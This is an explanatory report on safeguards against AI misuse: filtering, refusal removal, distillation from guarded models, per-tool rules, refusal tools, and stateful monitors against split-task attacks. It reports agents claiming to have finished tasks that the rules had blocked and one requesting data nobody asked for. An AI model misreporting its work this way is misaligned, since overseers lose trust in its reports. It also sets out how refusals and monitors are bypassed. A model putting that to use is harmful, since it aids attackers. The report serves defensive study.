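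A filtered model can also use information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

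The researchers handed the model the right passage and did not test whether it could find one, so presenting the finding as a warning about search tools, as is often done, goes a little further than the experiment. They also designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a correct answer shows that the model can read but is little evidence that it could turn several papers into a working plan.

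O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could read the sources directly, which limits the uplift. This probably understates the uplift, since novices with language models in Zhang's study did far better on biology tasks than novices with only the internet. However, those models already contained relevant knowledge, so a fairer test would give novices a filtered model with a search tool.

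Filtering did not always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which had similar general ability and the full amount of biology data, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Half the data on a subject may be enough for a model to learn it. Casper and colleagues think the outcome may also depend on how developers filter. Filtering that works for a whole scientific field seems to fail for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness.

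### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, while trying to keep its general coding skills. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

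*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model had scored 33%. The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it. Filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than its last one.

The comparison with O'Brien and colleagues is loose. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the two models' sizes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the new filtering limited only what Moonshot added later, not what the base had already learned from its original data. The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot built it, and anyone can now download the weights and train the model on the security tasks that Moonshot left out.

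### How far open models trail

Removing refusals can't give an attacker more than the model's underlying ability, so the danger depends on how good the best open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's newly released open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

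Other measures give similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months on a general index of capabilities and 4.4 months by the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap in hacking is wider. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These gaps limit how long a closed model's refusals can keep a new ability out of reach. If a closed model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw and refuses to do so for attackers, an open-weight model may be able to find the same kind of flaw about half a year later, and its users can remove the refusals. Software companies can still use the delay to find and repair the flaws, but a delay helps less against threats that take years to prepare for.

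Benchmark scores don't measure the hardware needed to run a model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the risk of misuse of such large models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and so has an interest in the question. The framework also notes that one group can alter a model and pass the result on to many others. Those recipients don't have to fine-tune the model themselves, but they still need the hardware to run it.

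## Training other models on permitted answers

To make an open-weight model more skilled, an attacker can fine-tune it on answers from a stronger closed model, using only answers that the closed model's developer permits.

Training a weaker model on permitted answers works because skills carry over between tasks in the same field. Suppose a developer forbids its model from helping anyone make a wedding cake. A user asks it for 5,000 recipes for bread, biscuits and pies, then fine-tunes a weaker model on the replies. None of the replies describes a wedding cake or any part of one, but the weaker model gets better at choosing quantities and ordering steps, so its wedding cake recipes improve too. The user needs the strong model only while collecting training data, whereas someone who splits a task between two models needs the strong one each time. The strong model's developer also can't see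 what the weaker model does afterwards.

### Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight tasks related to chemical weapons, a subject Anthropic had built filters to block. They wrote harmless requests in a neighbouring area of chemistry, collected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuned open-weight models on about 5,000 of the request-answer pairs. Before collecting the answers, they screened out subjects with an evident use in weapons, so that any improvement would come from harmless material.

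The four open-weight models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters. All were versions with their refusals already removed, so a higher score after training would reflect greater skill, not greater willingness. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (*F* − *W*) ÷ (*S* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's score before training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the strong model's score when a jailbreak bypasses its refusals. If the weak model scores 2, the fine-tuned version 3.2 and the strong model 5, the training has recovered (3.2 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2), or 40%, of the gap.

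Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% on average across the eight tasks, the most of the four. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, recovered 24.7%.

Two baselines tested whether the strong model was needed. In the weak-only baseline, each open-weight model went through the same process but trained on its own answers. In the other, each model trained on free chemistry textbooks. Both baselines produced small gains at best and sometimes made the models worse. The weak-only result is good evidence that Claude's answers mattered, because that baseline differed mainly in which model wrote the training data. The textbook baseline is a less demanding comparison, because the textbooks cover only school and undergraduate material, and specialist literature might have helped more.

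The models might also have scored better just by imitating Claude's style. To check this, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on Claude's answers in other subjects, which were similar in length and layout. Training on biology and more distant branches of chemistry recovered 7% to 17% of the gap, compared with 34% for the closest subject, a difference that style can't account for.

### How reliable the scores are

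An earlier grading method counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good answers, this method penalised only 10.5% of the mistakes. They replaced it with a second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compares each stage of an answer with the same stage in reference answers. The new grader penalised 50.9% of the mistakes.

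Experts on chemical weapons then judged 120 pairs of answers, covering four of the eight tasks. The AI grader preferred the same answer as the experts 88% of the time. The term count matched their choice 75% of the time, and picking the longer answer would have matched it 72% of the time.

The AI grader is therefore fairly good at picking the better of two answers. It is much less reliable at judging whether an answer would work, because it missed about half the planted mistakes and a single mistake can ruin a procedure. The choice of grader also changes the result considerably, since Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by the term count instead of 38.8%.

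Nobody tried to carry out any of the instructions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that recovering 39% of a gap in written scores could correspond to a much smaller increase in what an attacker can actually do.

### Stronger teachers and more data

In both the Anthropic and OpenAI families, each newer model produced more effective training data. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap when trained on the harmless answers from Claude Opus 4, released in 2025.

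That percentage is easy to misread because *S* in the formula is still the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rather than the new teacher's. In the invented example, a fine-tuned model that reaches 4.1 has recovered 70% of the gap to a strong model scoring 5. If the new teacher scores 7, the student has closed only 42% of the gap to its teacher. The student's own capability matters more for safety than the size of that gap. If closed models go far beyond the point where they become dangerous, an open-weight model could pass that point while still being much less capable than the closed models.

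More data also helped, but scores on some tasks levelled off after about 500 examples, while others kept rising up to 10,000. An attacker can collect more examples by paying for more answers.

All the models in the experiment are old, and today's best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so training on permitted answers has a smaller gap to close. It is not known how much this training would improve a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, or whether the effect is as large outside chemistry.

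### What the safeguards still prevented

Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on harmful answers obtained by getting past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. Training on these answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for training on Claude's harmless answers. Restricting an attacker to permitted answers therefore removed about a third of the gain from training.

This comparison probably understates the protection. Someone with an unguarded Claude wouldn't need to train another model, because they could ask Claude directly, which by definition closes 100% of the gap. With the safeguards working, the same person closes between a third and two-fifths of the gap by training one on permitted answers.

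The study puts more weight on a different comparison: harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 (71.1%) improved Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). This shows that a newer model can outweigh the benefit of an older model's safeguards. But measuring how much Opus 4's own safeguards prevent would require training Llama on its harmful answers too.

Stricter filters did not solve the problem. An early demonstration version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 99.92% of the original harmless requests, which stopped that version of the experiment and would seriously hinder chemists with legitimate questions. The researchers then collected about 4,000 answers to a different set of harmless questions. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap when trained on these answers, compared with 47.2% when trained on answers from a similar model without the filter, so the answers the filter allowed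 were just as useful for training.

### Distillation between companies

Training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that distils a competitor's model normally wants a better product, but a student that gains general skill also gains some harmful skill. If the company publishes the student's weights, anyone can use both kinds of skill.

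In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, over 3,000 times as many as Kaunismaa and colleagues used. The exchanges mostly targeted Claude's programming, reasoning and tool use. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request that no safeguard against harmful answers would block. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition across many accounts.

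The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes an advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six build their models. They alleged, for example, that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. They judged the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them.

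None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own scientific strength.

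*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also carried by AsiaOne, reported an earlier Reuters review that found military researchers training their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

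OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, but distillation is not illegal in itself. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official's view supports Washington's case for tighter controls, and the developers have reasons to play down distillation. A large number of exchanges is evidence that a company wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much they improved the company's model.

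### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it published no measurements to support this. The prediction is plausible because a student trained only on the teacher's answers to harmless questions has no examples of the teacher refusing. The student may already refuse some requests, but this training can make it less likely to do so.

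*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports the most dramatic result. For about $12, the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful medical prompts, up from 46% before training. But Meditron-7B itself gave unsafe answers to 66%, so Llama had little safe behavior to learn from it, and the experiment is a poor guide to the effects of training on answers from a well-guarded model.

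Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled larger models from the same families into them, using ordinary instructions and answers. They also varied the format of the training text, either including or leaving out the special markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. The table shows the share of requests on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, that each student complied with:

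| Student | Before | Distilled, with chat markers | Distilled, without markers | Fine-tuned without a teacher, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

All three students became less safe when distilled with chat markers, but the last column suggests that the teacher caused only part of the decline. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same instructions without a teacher reduced its safety as much as distilling it did. Much of the decline may therefore be the same effect that Qi and colleagues saw when fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. Leaving out the markers reduced the safety loss in every model, but instruction-following also improved less.

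A teacher model can pass on its tendency to accept or avoid harm to students trained on its answers, even when those answers have nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models only on the correct answers. The students then had to choose between a business objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the risk-accepting one. The figures for a student from IBM's Granite family were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models.

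The students' refusals of harmful requests did not follow the same pattern. The two teachers refused about equally often, so there was no difference for the students to inherit, and the result doesn't rule out that refusals can be inherited. A decisive test would use teachers with very different refusal rates.

Developers can also distil refusals on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, and the student models became safer without refusing harmless requests. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on a teacher's safe refusals and found that they became easier to jailbreak.

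Models from the accused companies vary widely in how often they refuse requests. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, called the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 mixed and found that they allowed it to help develop software exploits. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of prompts on appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, and was only 9 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous prompt than a harmless one. Each company chooses what safety training to add after any distillation, so these results can't isolate the effect of distillation.

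Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, helped with exploits without objecting, but was much worse at them than the leading American models. It scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, while the American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Guarded models supply plenty of ordinary programming answers but few working exploits, so a model trained on their answers could become good at programming but remain mediocre at hacking. That would fit Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, in which harmful answers had an advantage over harmless ones, but Moonshot's more limited access to advanced chips could also explain some of the gap.

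## Safeguards on actions, sequences and access

A filter that checks one answer at a time can't cancel a payment, connect a request to one made last week, or identify the user. Developers and the firms that build on their models can add other safeguards that do these things. Researchers have measured checks on tool calls and on sequences of requests well enough to weigh their benefits against their drawbacks, but the case for controlling access still rests mostly on reasoning.

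### Rules for each tool call

Ordinary software can check a tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. Cartagena and Teixeira tested such rules in the GAP benchmark by running every scenario with no rules, with rules that only recorded violations, and with rules that blocked them. Each workplace had five or six rules. Some specified which roles could use a tool and with what inputs, while others removed personal data from tool outputs. In the train-booking firm, a rule might let only the travel desk's agent call `book_seat` and send every other agent a denial message.

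With blocking on and a neutral prompt, all six models leaked personal data less often. The fall ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. The largest fall was 34 points when the prompt encouraged tool use, and 13 when it stressed safety and there were fewer leaks to prevent. But GLM-4.7 leaked data in 57% of neutral runs, averaged over the three settings, which implies that more than a third of its runs still leaked with blocking on. Some leaks may have remained because the rules find personal data by matching patterns, which can miss data in an unexpected form.

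The rules had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest difference was 4.5 points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more. This result is unsurprising because models learned of a rule only when it blocked a call. Such rules limit damage without making the model more careful. They can stop a bad payment if someone has written a rule that covers it.

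Legitimate runs broke a rule more often when the prompt encouraged tool use (7.7%) than under the neutral and safety prompts (about 2%). In some of these runs, blocking the action that broke the rule would not have disrupted the task. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 had to check a single logging setting. It retrieved the value and then requested the entire configuration, which nobody had asked for.

Models also react differently when a rule blocks a tool call. In Cartagena and Teixeira's early observations, some stopped, others tried different tools, and a few reported finishing a task that the rules had blocked. A firm that uses such rules should therefore check the log of tool calls rather than rely on the model's report.

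### Judging the request before using tools

Fixed rules can block a tool call only if someone foresaw it. SafeKeep, a system by Pan and colleagues, instead has the model judge each request before it can use any tools. Because tool specifications in schema format weaken refusals, SafeKeep uses plain-text versions for this step.

SafeKeep runs the same model twice. In the first run, the model uses the request, the agent's instructions and plain-text tool descriptions to classify whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If it classifies the request as safe, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its usual tool schemas. If it classifies the request as unsafe, the tools stay off and the software begins the reply with a short refusal, which the model completes.

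Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that made the same judgment from schemas reached 45.0%, so the plain-text format accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement.

Pan and colleagues also report accuracy over equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks handled correctly follows from that:

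harmless tasks handled = 2 × accuracy − harmful tasks refused

| Model | Harmful refused: no check | Schema check | Plain-text check | Harmless handled: no check | Schema check | Plain-text check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 6% | 72% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 37% | 73% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 71% | 80% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39% | 66% | 57% | 94% | 57% | 87% |

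GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful tasks with plain text than with schemas. Its schema check also refused a large share of harmless tasks, which explains this odd result and means the plain-text version was better overall.

With SafeKeep, the average share of harmless tasks handled correctly fell from 98% to 89%. The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary users, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks closely resemble its harmful ones. SafeKeep also adds a model call to every request. It gives some protection against instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, reducing the average success rate of such attacks from 25.6% to 2.5%.

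### Refusal as a tool

A check at the start can miss a danger that appears only after the agent opens a file or reads a web page. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the refusal tool from MOSAIC, a system that lets the agent check again before any action. The agent writes a plan, may write out a safety check, and then either calls a tool or refuses. Refusing is also a tool call, so an agent trained to respond with tool calls can refuse in the same format.

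Without any retraining, the two models' results changed as follows:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% → 92% | 0% → 91% |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 31% → 7% | 11% → 6% |
| Harm score, harmful tasks not refused | 31% → 67% | 11% → 57% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% → 19% | 0% → 24% |
| Success of instructions injected into tool results | 67% → 27% | 3% → 2% |

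The zeros in the first row may partly reflect how the researchers counted refusals, so the harm scores are a better guide. By that measure, GPT-4o improved a lot. GPT-5's harm score fell by only 5 points, and it refused nearly a quarter of the harmless tasks. For most firms, that reduction in harm would be too small to justify so many refusals.

The harm score is high on tasks the model did not refuse, but these make up fewer than one in ten of the harmful tasks. Agarwal and colleagues think most of them are tasks the model doesn't recognise as harmful, so it completes them as it would any other. A refusal tool can't help when the model doesn't recognise the harm.

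Agarwal and colleagues also trained four open-weight models to work this way. An AI judge compared pairs of complete runs at the same task, and training rewarded the run the judge considered safer and more appropriate. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 18% to 9%. Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, and the success rate of injected instructions rose from 28% to 39%.

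The written safety check seems to matter as well as the refusal tool. Qwen refused 87% of harmful tasks after the full training, but only 59% when the researchers trained it with the tool and without the check. Six repeats of the full training gave refusal rates between 75% and 94%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Stateful monitoring

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules for individual actions have limited effect when the harm comes from a combination of permitted steps. For example, an agent might be allowed to query a list of patients and a database of medications, and the two results together might show which drugs each patient takes. Stateful monitoring is meant to catch such combinations.

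Brown and colleagues built a monitor that follows each user:

1. A classifier scores every request for how harmful it looks.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved requests together and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses that user's later requests.

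In the detective game, if the questions about the library and the left-handed suspects both scored high enough to stay in the saved set, the model in the third step could use their answers to identify the thief.

Brown and colleagues measured the benefit by AUROC, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one. A classifier trained on examples of split questions scored 0.76 on single requests and only 0.79 when it judged all of a user's requests together. With the larger Llama 3 70B as the judge, the same change raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86, though the monitor would still rank about one pair in seven in the wrong order. False alarms also became much more common when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

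The harmless users in this test were simulated, and their requests came from biology and cybersecurity questions that models normally answer. They are harder to tell apart from attackers than people asking for recipes would be, but they make the test a fair one of what would happen to biologists and security staff, whom such a monitor is most likely to block by mistake.

### Comparing requests across all users

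Brown and colleagues assume that the service can tell which user sent each request. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and compares each new request with earlier requests from all users. The system uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The first encoder captures what a request literally asks. If a nearly identical request has come in before, the system repeats its earlier decision, which helps keep common harmless questions from being blocked. Otherwise, it uses the second encoder, which Sun and colleagues trained to give similar numbers to different parts of the same harmful task, even when the parts have no subject in common. The system blocks the new request if its numbers are close enough to those of an earlier request.

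TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 76% of the harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that checked a fixed window of recent requests caught a similar share of tasks but blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. TwinGate's first block came, on average, between the second and third request, so an attacker would usually already have one or two answers. In a simulated attack by an AI agent, TwinGate cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, and the rate stayed below 20% when the attacker tried to evade it.

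Even a low error rate can block many harmless requests on a busy service. Suppose a company receives a million harmless requests and 100 split harmful tasks in a day. At these rates, it would disrupt 76 of the tasks and wrongly block up to 2,000 requests, or up to about 26 for every task disrupted.

TwinGate needs fairly little compute. On four data-centre chips, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, with a delay under 0.3 seconds for 99% of them. Memory is a tighter limit, because one chip holds about 6 million past requests, which is only an hour of traffic at full speed. Merging similar entries preserved most of the protection with a store a quarter the size of the total traffic, but covering weeks of requests would still require much more hardware.

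Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that stateful monitoring generally depends on linking requests to the same user.

### Retrieving related requests

Liao and colleagues' method finds related requests, then judges them together. An encoder retrieves the five earlier requests most likely to serve the same purpose as the new one. A language model then reads all six, infers what task they support, and labels that task harmful or harmless. Ordinary search tools are poor at finding related requests because they look for similar wording. Questions about batteries, motors and sensors may all belong to one robotics project but have few words in common. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small encoder on requests that came from the same task.

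With five retrieved requests, the system detected 59% to 77% of harmful cases, depending on which language model judged them. With only one retrieved request, it detected 39% to 54%. Of the cases it flagged as harmful, 86% to 95% were harmful, but a far larger share of flags would be false in real traffic, where harmful tasks are much rarer.

Better retrieval alone would not raise these figures much. Judging models given five requests that definitely belonged to the same task still recognised only 62% to 78% of harmful cases. Much of the remaining difficulty is in working out what the requests are for.

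Retrieval also gets harder in realistic traffic. Among 50,000 requests from real users, the encoder's top match came from the right task 96% of the time. The rate fell to 77% when the researchers added other split tasks and requests that looked similar but had different purposes. For harmful tasks alone, none of the five encoders tested exceeded 62% under those conditions.

### Privacy and mistaken blocks

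All these monitors require a company to keep some record of past requests. Brown and colleagues' version keeps relatively little, but it selects each person's most suspicious-looking requests, which may include questions about an illness, a crime they suffered or a novel they are writing. TwinGate stores lists of numbers representing everyone's requests, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them indefinitely would violate privacy principles. Liao and colleagues' system has to keep the text of old requests because a language model reads it.

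AI companies already keep chat histories for memory features, but searching them for signs of misuse is a different use. Liao and colleagues say a company would first have to solve problems with consent, retention and access to the records.

A mistaken block is also harder to explain when it depends on history. If a chatbot refuses one question, the user can reword it or ask why. But if Brown and colleagues' monitor labels a user harmful, that user loses access because of a pattern across many questions, none of which broke a rule. With TwinGate, the pattern may include requests from strangers. Companies could reduce this problem by sending flagged cases to a human reviewer instead of blocking them automatically. Liao and colleagues recommend something similar, describing their method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defence.

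### Permissions and trusted users

The simplest way to keep an agent from misusing a tool is not to connect it. A travel firm's agent that only looks up train times doesn't need `book_seat`. If the agent does need to book seats, the firm can give it a payment card with a low limit or require a person to confirm each purchase. The bank can enforce the card's limit even if the model misjudges the request or the scaffold has a fault, and whether the instruction came from the user or from a hidden line on a web page. However, these safeguards reduce what the agent can do without help, and a person who has to confirm every purchase may stop reading the details.

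Tool descriptions are a poor substitute for permissions. In the GAP benchmark, models called tools despite descriptions making clear that the tools held sensitive data. Cartagena and Teixeira propose adding standard labels to each tool's schema for whether it exposes personal data, whether its actions can be undone and what authorisation it requires. Software could enforce rules based on these labels without anyone writing new rules for each workplace. Models would probably need training before they responded to the labels.

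Permissions can also depend on who the user is, which gives a company more information than the wording alone when a request is dual-use. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), by April OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who could use their most sensitive abilities. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

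In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a more capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview, and access to the general GPT-5.5 model through the programme. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, verified defenders get fewer refusals from the company's classifiers, but the programme still blocks activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. The output filters therefore remain in place, but their settings depend on the user.

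According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must show government identification and pass "know your customer" checks like those that banks use. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, or their accounts return to standard access. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI's help pages list two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

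A passkey makes it harder to steal a trusted account, and an identity check makes it harder for someone who has lost access to return under another name. The identity check also helps a stateful monitor link requests more reliably. Neither prevents a verified person from misusing their access. Honest users have to hand over identity documents, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than staff at a large security firm. To measure the benefit, a company would have to compare misuse by trusted and ordinary accounts, including misuse it discovered only later. These checks don't protect open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account.

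### Legal duties downstream in the EU

Once a model leaves its developer, other firms decide which of these safeguards to use. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when those duties also fall on someone who modifies the model.

Under the main test, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's high-impact category and a third of 10²³ for others. Most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that few modifications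 are likely to reach it for now, although the Commission expects more to do so in future. Even a firm that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

This test measures the size of a change, not its danger. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model once on 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁶), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower fixed limit, a third of 10²³, is more than 10,000 times higher. Yet far fewer than 5,000 examples can remove a model's refusals. Someone who publishes a model altered in this way would not normally become its provider under the guidelines, though other laws may still apply.

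According to PPC Land, a model's developer remains responsible for the model, while a firm that builds it into a system for the EU market is responsible for that system. The travel firm would therefore be responsible for its booking agent, including the tools and permissions the firm gave it. This makes sense because only the firm knows what the agent can access, but a small travel company is much less able than an AI developer to test how a model behaves with those tools.

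The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, assigns some of that testing to developers. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate these models with scaffolds and tools that match their expected use. The commitment doesn't cover a firm that later connects the model to a tool the developer didn't anticipate.

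## Do restrictions move attackers, or leave gaps where they were?

Restricting what a model says lowers risk only to the extent that attackers' remaining options are worse. If the next-best option is nearly as good, the restriction achieves little, even if it never fails.

### The best-route model

Suppose someone wants a forbidden train booking and can try three routes. Asking a model directly works 90% of the time, splitting the task into harmless-looking requests works 50% of the time, and using an open-weight model without refusals works 30% of the time. The attacker knows these rates and takes the best open route. Closing that route is then worth the difference between it and the next best:

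value of closing the best route = (its success rate) − (success rate of the next best route)

Perfect refusal training closes the direct route but lowers the attacker's success rate only from 90% to 50%. Stateful monitoring that stopped all split tasks would then lower it to 30%. The closed model's developer can't reduce the remaining 30%, because it doesn't control the open-weight model.

Monitoring for split tasks gains nothing until refusals block direct requests, because until then the attacker has no reason to split anything. A developer that tried monitoring first might abandon it as useless, although it would add 20 points once refusals worked.

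Better refusals also stop helping once splitting the task works as well as asking directly. Training that cuts the success rate of direct requests from 90% to 50% already delivers the whole 40-point gain. Cutting it further, to 1%, would greatly improve a published refusal score, but the attacker would split the task and still succeed 50% of the time.

### Cost and skill

Attackers also care about effort. Suppose each route has a cost in time and money. The expected gain is the success rate multiplied by what the booking is worth to the attacker, minus the cost:

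| Route | Success rate | Cost | Expected gain if the booking is worth £100 | Expected gain if it is worth £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 90% | £5 | £85 | £40 |
| Split the task | 50% | £30 | £20 | −£5 |
| Open-weight model | 30% | £25 | £5 | −£10 |

When the direct route closes, attackers who value the booking at £100 switch to splitting, while those who value it at £50 give up because both remaining routes cost more than they return. If 60 of 100 attackers are in the £50 group, successful bookings fall from 90 to 20. If everyone had switched to splitting, 50 bookings would still have succeeded.

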